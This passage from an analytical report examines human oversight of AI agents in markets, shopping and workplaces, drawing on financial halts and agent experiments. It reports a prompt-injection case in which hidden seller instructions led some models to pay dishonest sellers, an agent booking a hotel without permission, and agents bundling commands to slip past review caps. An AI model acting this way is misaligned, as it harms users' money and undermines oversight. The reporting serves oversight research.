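Checking 300 deals takes two and a half hours and reveals a common problem about as well in a batch of a million as in a batch of 10,000. One person can therefore still notice common problems when there are too many deals to review them all.

Reviewing a sample can reveal a problem without removing it. If 1% of the 10,000 deals are bad, a sample of 300 contains about three of the 100 bad ones. The other 97 go through unless the employee holds the whole batch or works out what the three have in common. She will also usually miss rare disasters. If only one deal in the batch is ruinous, she has a 3% chance of picking it.

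The calculation also assumes that she recognizes a bad deal when she reads it. If she caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, 300 checks would give her a 34% chance of finding one. She would need about 2,200 checks, or 18 hours of reading, to reach 95%. The sample also has to be random, because the first 300 entries in the log may all come from a few busy agents that work well.

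Batching also helps when many individually reasonable actions add up to harm, as in a bidding spiral, because a reviewer who sees all the bids together before any takes effect can spot the pattern.

A daily batch therefore restores human judgment if someone reads it and can hold it back. How much it slows the agents depends on what the marketplace holds. If it holds only finished deals, the camera sale takes one night. If it holds every message until the next morning, the half-dozen messages take about a week, and each agent writes without knowing what its rivals wrote that day. A simulation of that marketplace would have to impose the same schedule even if it left out the human reviewer.

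### Batches too short for a person

Most financial exchanges process orders one by one in the order they arrive. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that exchanges should instead collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which everyone who trades gets the same price. This kind of batching is unrelated to human review.

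For example, three buyers bid $103, $102 and $100 for a share during the same interval, and three sellers ask for $99, $101 and $104. The exchange looks for a price at which equal numbers want to buy and sell. At $101.50, only the two highest bidders and the two cheapest sellers trade, regardless of who sent an order first.

Under the usual system, an exchange acts on whichever message reaches it first. If a seller has a standing offer at $100 when news makes the share worth $101, the seller tries to cancel while other traders try to buy. Firms therefore spend heavily to gain tiny fractions of a second. With an auction every tenth of a second, a trader who hears the news a ten-thousandth of a second before everybody else benefits only if it arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens about one time in 1,000. Otherwise the seller has time to cancel. If the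 seller fails to, the other traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up towards $101.

*A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a slide presentation on the proposal, describes intervals of 10 or 100 milliseconds as "a long time for a computer," but they are too short for a person even to read an order. Budish, Cramton and Shim also wrote to the US futures regulator that batching would probably leave more orders waiting on both sides of the market, making very small, very fast crashes less likely. This benefit would not require human attention.

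Batch auctions also change how language-model traders perform, as Chupilkin's call market showed. A researcher who simulates a market with frequent batch auctions must include the auctions but can leave out a reviewer. "Batching" can describe a real system with or without human review, so the researcher has to find out how long the interval lasts and whether anyone looks at the orders.

### Why a cap on each agent isn't enough

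Suppose a platform with 1,000 agents cuts each agent's allowance from 60 actions an hour to ten. The hourly total falls from 60,000 to 10,000. If each reviewer can examine 120 actions an hour, the platform would need about 83 reviewers to examine everything instead of 500. But if every operator then runs six agents instead of one, the total returns to 60,000 even though each agent obeys the cap. Extra agents are easy to add. Moltbook had about 88 registered agents for every human account in its first weeks, so a limit of one post an hour per agent would have allowed the average owner 88 posts an hour.

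A cap on the total closes this gap. Five reviewers can examine 600 actions an hour, so the platform could admit at most 600 an hour. But if it admitted them first come, first served, one operator with a thousand copies of an agent could use up most of the allowance, so the platform would also need a limit for each verified person or firm. For this reason, *Flow-by-Flow*, which deals with patent offices, courts and journals that receive large numbers of AI-written submissions, treats the identity check and the limit as inseparable.

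A cap on the number of items also encourages people to put more into each one. Patent applicants who may file only twice a year have a strong incentive to add claims and pages, which AI tools let them do with little effort, so reviewers' work grows even though the number of applications stays the same. Agents could do the same. A programming agent limited to ten actions an hour can write a script of forty commands and run it as one action, which is harder to review than forty separate commands.

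This is why *Flow-by-Flow* limits reviewers' hours instead of the number of items. A heavy application takes more of those hours, so the patent office finishes fewer applications that week and carries the rest over. By construction, reviewers never exceed the limit or have to skim to keep up, whatever arrives.

The cap protects the reviewers but doesn't shorten the wait. To keep the backlog from growing forever, the office must also restrict what enters the queue. The excess may then wait in a second line, enter a lottery or never reach a reviewer. In the median run of the *Flow-by-Flow* model, 50% of demand exceeds capacity after ten years even with all the proposed limits in place, compared with 82% if the institution only adds reviewers. After 20 years, both figures are above 90%. These numbers come from assumed growth rates, since no institution has tried the full design.

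Rate limits force an institution to decide openly who waits when there are more items than reviewers can examine. Without limits, overloaded reviewers approve items they haven't properly examined, and nobody can tell afterwards which ones those were. But people may respond to limits by taking their business to places without them. A shopping agent that can't get through on a capped marketplace can buy the same camera on an uncapped one, where nobody reviews the sale. A simulation of the capped marketplace alone would not include that purchase.

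Caps can also give people more time to react. In an earlier example, a pricing error that doubled every minute grew from $5 to about $5,000 during a ten-minute reaction. If the error spreads only when agents act, and a cap makes them act one-sixth as often, it doubles every six minutes and grows to about $16 in the same ten minutes. This works only if the agents spread their actions out, because an hourly cap still lets all 1,000 of them use their ten actions in the first second. Someone also has to be watching, because if nobody reacts, the loss still reaches about $5,000 after an hour.

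### What a five-second pause did in 2010

Halts have a longer record than batches or caps, mostly from financial markets. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the crash to a large automated sale on a day when worries about Greek debt had already made traders nervous.

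At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In a similar sale within the previous year, the group had entered some orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time, it used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

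1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts.
2. Their rapid trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
3. Few other buyers appeared, and the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 and increased their holdings by only about 200.
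4. Orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-Mini lost 5.1% in about 13 minutes and gained 6.4% over the next 23.

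Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but the safeguard didn't require an investigation. It detects when a series of stop orders (standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level) is about to set off a cascade. As the CFTC explained shortly after the crash, the pause lets new orders arrive and restore balance. The price recovered because buyers returned, even though the fund's program hadn't changed. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising.

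A single episode can't prove that the pause brought buyers back. They might have returned anyway because the E-Mini had become so cheap, and some who bought in the next few minutes were probably people. Still, the timing is striking, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, which would keep fast traders from getting ahead of everyone else. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Five seconds can give other programs time to send orders, but people need longer to work out what the news means.

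### When people took over

People played a much larger part in the stock market that afternoon. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop after a large price move, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. At about 2:45, many of these systems stopped.

The people in charge then had to consider whether the prices were real or a data error, how much the firm had already lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firm with shares it had meant to pass on. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. According to the CFTC and SEC report, some firms offered worse prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

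Sell orders kept arriving while these people were thinking. In some stocks, the only buy orders left were penny placeholders that firms had posted to meet a formal duty to quote a price, and shares traded at that price. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000. By about 3:00, people had checked their data and returned, and most prices were back to normal.

The firms' pauses let people use their judgment, but for several minutes they made the market worse. Everyone else kept trading with fewer buyers, whereas the futures pause stopped everyone at once, so no orders could execute while buyers were absent. An operator who halts one agent to consider the situation may likewise make things worse for the agents that keep trading.

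People also intervened after the market closed. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40, which covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. A simulation with only the trading programs and the five-second pause might reproduce the fall in the E-Mini quite well, but it would omit the withdrawal of buyers from the stock market and count losses that the exchanges later reversed.

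### Longer halts and their record

After the crash, US regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks and later replaced them with price bands. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* announced the bands in 2012, along with changes to the rules for halting the whole market. Each stock's band is set around its average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% either way for large companies. Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops.

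| Type of halt | What triggers it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Futures pause, as in 2010 | A likely cascade of stop orders | 5 seconds |
| Price-band pause | One stock stays at the edge of its range for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | The rest of the day |

A five-minute halt is long enough for a trader to look for news about a company, and a fifteen-minute halt is long enough for a firm to change its programs' settings. People can therefore intervene during these halts, though the rules don't require anyone to review anything before trading resumes.

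As the coronavirus pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days (the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th), each time triggering a 15-minute market-wide halt. On the first three days, the index closed lower than it had been at the halt. It never reached the 13% threshold during trading, but it might not have done so without the halts either. A pause can correct a temporary shortage of buyers, but it couldn't reverse this decline, which reflected real news about the economy.

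The price bands had their hardest test on August 24, 2015. Before US markets opened, the E-Mini had already fallen 5%, the most its rules allowed. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange then delayed the opening of nearly half the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which themselves trade like stocks. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they could no longer see what the holdings were worth. Fund prices plunged, setting off trading pauses. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) counts 1,278 pauses across the market, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each.

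The pauses often failed to stabilize trading. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, notes that some began within a minute of trading starting or restarting. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that price limits, including those in the auctions that ended the pauses, slowed the rebound. After sellers had pushed a fund's price too low, these limits restricted how quickly buyers could raise it.

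Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in these funds to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of firms willing to take the other side, so the safeguards weren't solely to blame. But a halt in one place can deprive traders elsewhere of information they need, as it did that morning. The same could happen among AI agents if one marketplace stopped while others were using its prices.

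### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Suppose a trader thinks there is a chance $h$ of a halt before she had planned to sell, and that being unable to sell would cost her $C$. Selling now costs her $s$, because the price is poor. She sells now if

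$$hC > s$$

If $C$ is $1,000 and $s$ is $50, she sells once she thinks the chance of a halt is above 5%. Her sale lowers the price a little, which makes a halt more likely, so other traders cross their own thresholds and sell too.

The most suggestive case comes from China, which introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On both January 4 and January 7, the market fell 5%, then reached the 7% threshold within ten minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were close together, so traders had good reason to sell quickly once trading restarted. But prices also tend to fall quickly in an ordinary panic, and nobody can observe how those two days would have gone without the rule.

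The US halts of March 2020 provide even less evidence about the magnet effect, because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, leaving very little trading to examine for acceleration. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar falls with and without a nearby threshold.

A researcher could make that comparison directly in a simulation by running the same agents in the same falling market twice and telling them about the halt only in the second run. If they sell sooner in the second run, the threshold itself is responsible. The result would apply to a deployment with the same agents and rules, but it wouldn't show whether human traders do the same.

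### The price of waiting

A tenth of a second costs most traders almost nothing, but longer waits can cost them the deal. Suppose the camera buyer takes 40 minutes to approve his agent's purchase and, on average, one other buyer an hour would take the camera at once. The chance that someone else gets it first is

$$1 - e^{-40/60} \approx 49\%$$

Halts also prevent trades that would have done no harm. An investor who urgently needs cash can't sell during a 15-minute halt. Canceling trades afterwards avoids the wait but can discourage firms from trading. On May 6, 2010, firms gave fear of cancellation as one reason they hesitated to trade when the market most needed buyers.

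Rate limits may also burden people they aren't meant for. After the Flash Crash, regulators and exchanges around the world responded with measures that included caps on how many messages a trader could send. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that fast traders would pass the cost of such limits on to others, and that the least sophisticated investors would pay the most. They prefer pauses built into the exchange, which apply to everyone at the same time.

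Competition makes it hard for one firm to slow down. A 40-minute wait for approval would give nobody an advantage if every buyer had to wait, but if only careful buyers wait, they lose about half their cameras to buyers whose agents act at once. Because of those lost deals, the marketplace's records would contain fewer purchases that a person had approved, and an agent-only simulation would match the records better.

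## Trading and buying by software agents

Trading programs send orders far too fast for anyone to approve, so financial markets seem an obvious place for simulations without people. Shopping agents are newer, spend much smaller sums and usually act for one person. In both settings, people can make most of their decisions before the agents start, so a simulation can leave people out, but only until someone needs to step in again.

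### What counts as automated trading

Estimates of the automated share of trading differ widely because they measure different things. The consultancy Crisil Coalition Greenwich reports that investment firms' trading desks were running nearly 40% of their orders through algorithms at the start of 2026. For desks in the UK and continental Europe, it puts the share at about 35% of trading volume and notes that compliance teams are wary of raising it much further.

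High-frequency trading is a narrower category, and its figures are older. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reports two estimates by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The estimates cover 100 European stocks in May 2013, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

| What ESMA counted | Share of value traded | Share of trades | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
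| Only firms that specialize in high-frequency trading | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Any firm's high-frequency trading in a given stock | 43% | 49% | 76% |

Programs sent most of the orders but accounted for less than half of the money. According to an undated WatersTechnology article, high-frequency trading makes up just over half of US stock market volume. All these proportions may have changed considerably since.

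Automated trading also involves human decisions. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), EU law counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines individual parameters of an order other than where to send it. A fund manager who decides to sell 100,000 shares and leaves the timing to a program is therefore trading algorithmically. The large sale behind the 2010 Flash Crash was made this way.

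People also choose the trading strategies, place stop orders and set position limits, which cap how much of a stock or other asset a firm may hold. US rules require brokers with direct market access to set credit and capital limits in advance and to have controls that block orders exceeding them. A simulation can include such limits in its environment, but it is harder to simulate what people do when the limits fail.

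### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, a US broker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight handled roughly 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's order in the case, traces the fault back nine years:

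1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician updated seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked his work.
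4. On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending small orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

From 212 customer orders, Knight's router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so if each trade took 30 seconds to review, Knight would have needed about 44,000 reviewers to keep up.

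But staff had received warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. An internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, starting at about 8:01, that named the router and an error labeled "Power Peg disabled." Nobody acted on the emails before trading began or used them to find the fault afterwards.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight couldn't match to customers' orders. The account mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring program didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

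The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings and agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

### Was speed or inattention to blame?

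The trades happened too fast for anyone to check each one, and each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. But speed doesn't explain why nobody acted in the 89 minutes before the market opened, when reading one email might have been enough to prevent the loss.

Inattention is only part of the explanation. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. People noticed the problem as soon as the market opened, but then spent most of an hour looking for its cause. Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted service to customers, which may have made employees hesitate.

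Knight's account had a position limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have stopped the router within seconds, even if the positions grew at only a tenth of that rate at first. The lack of automatic controls therefore seems a better explanation than speed or inattention.

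For a simulation, it helps to separate the program's contribution to the loss from the people's. If a fault loses $v$ dollars a minute and people stop it after $T$ minutes, the total loss is

$$L = vT$$

A simulation of the router and the market could estimate $v$, but $T$ depended on what people at Knight did. If they had stopped the router after five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been about $51 million. In a simulation without people, the router would have kept trading until the customer orders stopped or the firm ran out of money. The failed repair also shows that people can increase $v$ while trying to reduce $T$.

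### Testing market simulations against people

Economists were simulating markets without human participants long before language models existed. Their agent-based models usually contain many simple programs that follow fixed rules, such as buying when the price falls below a certain value. Economists commonly test these models by checking whether the simulated prices share general features of real ones, such as occasional very large moves and turbulent days that tend to follow one another.

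Passing that test doesn't show that people are unnecessary. Models with different rules can produce similar price patterns, and a researcher who already knows how a crash unfolded can adjust the rules until the simulated price falls by the right amount. The rules may also be based on human reactions. If a researcher programs buyers to withdraw after a 5% fall because real traders did so, the model still relies on a record of what people did. The test would be more convincing if the researcher fixed the rules first and then predicted an episode that wasn't used to choose them.

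Language models don't need trading rules written for them, so researchers can test how they trade on their own. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with AI agents in place of the human traders. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round. The buyers' maximum prices and the sellers' minimum prices both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. With these values, the market should settle at a price of $2.00 and six trades per round.

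No agent knew this or saw anyone else's limit. Each round lasted up to 300 turns. On each turn, the program picked an agent at random, showed it the history of offers and the best current ones, and let it make an offer. A trade took place whenever a buyer offered at least the lowest asking price. Struski and colleagues ran five rounds with each of three models from early 2026, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

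| Traders | Trades, round 1 to round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Typical distance from $2.00, round 1 to round 5 | Share of possible gains in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 to 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 to 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 72% |
| Smith's human traders | 5 to 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% to 3.5% | Not reported |

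The human traders' prices settled within about 7 cents of $2.00, compared with 23 cents for GPT-5.4 mini and 56 cents for Gemini. The smallest of the three models came closest to the human pattern, though Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

The larger GPT-5.4 model traded too little because its agents kept improving their offers by only one cent at a time. If the best buying and selling offers start a dollar apart, closing the gap takes about 100 one-cent steps, so 300 turns allow only about three trades. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades.

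More turns might therefore have produced more trades. Struski and colleagues accept this but reply that a slow market is less efficient until it settles. Their reply is persuasive if each turn takes a language model several seconds, but it would matter less in a market where 300 more turns took a fraction of a second.

The agents also relied too heavily on the first offer. In GPT-5.4's markets, the side that moved second almost always opened at its own limit price, giving up any profit on that offer. These agents could have asked for a better price first and conceded later.

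Like the Llama 4 cooperation experiment, these results are evidence against using language models as substitutes for people, but not against using GPT-5.4 agents to simulate a market of GPT-5.4 agents. Such a simulation could even show an exchange that rules designed for people may work badly for the agents now using it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that agents generally reached more stable and efficient matches under a formal mechanism than by negotiating freely.

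The experiment also matters for detecting collusion. Agents might charge more than the competitive price even when they are competing, and regulators could mistake this for collusion. To tell the two apart, regulators need to know how the same models trade when they aren't colluding.

### AI traders that act alike

Central banks and market regulators worry that AI traders will all respond to the same event in the same way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists financial markets as one of four areas where wider use of AI could affect financial stability. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (April 2026) reported that the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations, with a focus on such "herding."

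A simple calculation shows why similarity matters. Suppose each of $n$ agents has a probability $p$ of selling after some piece of news, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is $r$. On average, $np$ of them sell. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from that average, is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]}$$

If each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of selling, ten will sell on average. The standard deviation is three if they decide independently, but about 14 if the correlation between any two agents' decisions is 0.2. In that case, 30 or more agents could occasionally sell together without any single decision looking unusual.

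A simulation can easily exaggerate this danger by giving every agent the same model and prompt. It can also understate the danger by treating firms as independent when they all use one supplier. Researchers therefore need to know which models firms use, how similar the agents' instructions are, and whether people can interrupt the agents.

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) reports that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden warned in June 2026 that trading agents acting identically could amplify market swings, and that the Bank is researching "kill switches" for AI. Knight's experience suggests that a switch is of limited use unless the firm has decided when to use it. A researcher can include a program that triggers the switch in a simulation, but if a person triggers it, the researcher also needs to know how long people take to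 decide.

EU regulators have focused on controls that firms set up before they trade. In February 2026, ESMA issued non-binding guidance to national supervisors on testing trading algorithms and checking orders before they reach the market. The guidance includes a section on the use of AI.

So far, officials have described AI agents in trading mainly as a future risk. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that present systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. But the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly," and that the committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

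For now, simulations without people suit fast trading over seconds or perhaps a few minutes, as long as they include the limits and automatic stops that people have set. Over an hour, someone may disconnect a system or make a bad repair, as happened at Knight. Most agents in a simulation of today's markets should probably be conventional trading programs, with language-model agents used only to study what might come next.

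### A marketplace with no shoppers

Shopping usually leaves people much more time for review than trading does. In the *Magentic Marketplace* simulation, each customer's agent handles a single request for a restaurant or a contractor, and a real customer could easily check the result before paying.

Bansal and colleagues measured how well each purchase served the simulated customer in dollars:

$$U = VF - P$$

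$P$ is the price paid. $V$ is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, set at twice the average price of the items. $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dish costs $11 on average and the customer asks for a restaurant with live music. A customer who pays $11 gains $11 if the restaurant has live music. If it doesn't, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses $11.

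Requiring a person's approval before payment could prevent some of these mistakes. If 20% of purchases miss a requirement, the average gain is $6.60. If people caught 60% of the bad purchases, about the share that Yan's participants caught when judging unrequested actions, the average would rise to $7.92. This assumes that they approve every good purchase and buy nothing in place of the bad ones they refuse.

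Other failures would be harder for a customer to notice, because someone who sees one acceptable offer can't know that a cheaper restaurant was in the search results. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found.

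A person asked to approve the winning offer wouldn't see the agents' bias towards early offers either. The agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business.

Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest sellers. Some of these invented awards or hid instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest seller. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate.

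Customers in the simulation also never learned from a bad meal. Real customers could leave a review, avoid the restaurant or switch to another agent, and a dishonest seller might then lose business. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding this kind of learning in later work. They recommend that agents assist people rather than replace them, particularly in high-stakes purchases.

### What people missed in Project Deal

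Anthropic kept people out of the bargaining in *Project Deal* by design, not because the agents traded too fast for people to review. The agents made 186 deals in a week, each between two of the 69 participants, so the average participant had about five deals, which would have taken a few minutes to approve.

In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some participants Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

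Participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's deals higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that chance could easily produce.

People would probably have approved many of the worse deals. Asking them first might have stopped the purchase of a duplicate snowboard but would have done little to narrow the price gap between the models. A simulation without people may be a more reliable guide to the prices different models obtain than to the goods people end up owning.

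Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference to prices. Sellers who did so got about $6 more for their items, but almost all of that difference came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who did so didn't pay significantly less. A researcher simulating this market would therefore need realistic asking prices more than an exact copy of each owner's bargaining style. Instructions might matter more among strangers, since these participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues.

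### Consent before the purchase

A buyer can approve each purchase or give an agent permission in advance. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payment Protocol as the work of more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol records permission in cryptographically signed "Mandates," whose signatures let others verify what the buyer agreed to. A Mandate could cover one particular camera or any camera under $200.

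Other companies rely on limits. At an industry conference in autumn 2026, the banking platform OnePay told the technology newsletter Newcomer about "spend pockets" that cap how much an agent can spend. Browserbase, which sells software that lets agents use websites, said it was building a system that would allow an agent to log in and look around without buying anything.

Ilan Zerbib, founder of the payments company Sapiom, told a conference that he had asked his agent to help find a hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury hotel without his permission.

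| Form of consent | Effect on the Tokyo booking | What a simulation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | Zerbib could have refused it | Data on how people respond and how long they take |
| A spending cap | The payment fails only if the price exceeds the cap | The cap, enforced by the payment program |
| Permission to browse but not buy | The agent can only suggest the hotel | The same restriction on the agent's actions |

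A spending cap limits what one buyer can lose, but the combined losses across many buyers can still be large. If a million buyers each let their agents spend $200, and a fake bargain tricks every agent into spending the full amount, the buyers lose $200 million in total without anyone exceeding a limit. Each buyer may learn about the purchase only afterwards. A simulation without people could help researchers study this kind of failure.

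The total amount that agents actually buy is much harder to estimate. Browserbase's chief executive said that one customer's agent had made a $300,000 purchase with a credit card. His company sells the software, and even if he is right, total volume can't be estimated from one purchase. *Project Deal*'s $4,000 is better documented, but it comes from an experiment.

Some people in the industry were more cautious. Chime co-founder Ryan King said consumers aren't yet comfortable letting AI buy things for them directly. Max Rhodes of Faire, a marketplace for small businesses, doubted that retailers would soon let agents choose their stock. Both run companies that could profit from agent shopping, so their doubts are more informative than a vendor's optimistic forecast.

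Speed therefore doesn't yet justify leaving people out of most consumer shopping by agents. Someone booking a hotel or buying a camera usually has time to approve the payment, even if a particular product doesn't require it. The argument is stronger where agents make thousands of tiny payments for data or software, because the time a person would spend approving each one is worth more than the purchase. Zerbib expects most of the volume to come from such payments, but his company builds the systems that would carry them.

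## Agents at work in companies and AI laboratories

Most agents at work in companies answer employees' questions, prepare insurance paperwork, investigate software faults and write code, rather than trade or shop. An agent-only simulation would suit this work if the agents dealt mainly with one another and staff rarely changed what the agents did. Few of the agents in a 2025 survey met both conditions. Some software teams have since come closer to meeting them, and for several days in July 2026 a large group of agents at OpenAI met them almost completely.

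### Short runs with a person at the end

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. They looked for teams among their own professional contacts first, then widened the search. They also advertised a survey at AI events, in an online course and on social media. Of the 306 people who replied, they kept the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial with real users. Every question was optional, so fewer than 86 answered each one.

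| Finding | Share | Systems answering |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than five | 47% | 60 |
| People check whether its output is correct | 74% | 31 |
| Another model checks its output | 52% | 31 |
| It serves people rather than other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| It may take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 |

Only about five of the 67 systems served other software. Some of the rest may contain several agents that exchange messages, but a person receives the result.

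The ten-step figure measures how many steps an agent takes before it returns to a person, but not what the person does next. If an employee asks a question, gets an answer after six steps and moves on, that may count as a human intervention even though the employee changed nothing.

People take part in evaluating 74% of the 31 systems. Pan and colleagues say these systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show that people do most of the checking. It also counts checks made during development. Even if the systems were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

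Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could run in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches, so speed wasn't what kept people out of this work. Teams kept runs short because they didn't trust the agents with longer ones. In one company, an agent suggests repairs to a failing system and engineers carry them out. A simulation of that agent could show which repairs it suggests but not which ones the engineers make.

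Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. Their contacts were mostly in the Americas, and teams with failed or embarrassing systems had little reason to take part. Agents have also become much more capable since the survey ended in October 2025.

### Longer turns and fewer approvals

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports usage data from millions of interactions with the company's models. Over three months, the longest turns in Claude Code, timed from the user's message until the agent stopped, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were giving the agent more freedom and not just using better models.

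These long turns are rare. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, 45 minutes is the 99.9th percentile, so only about one turn in 1,000 lasts longer. The median turn takes about 45 seconds and hardly changed. A typical user therefore has a chance to redirect the agent within a minute. A simulation of a single turn can still leave the user out, unless the user interrupts during that turn.

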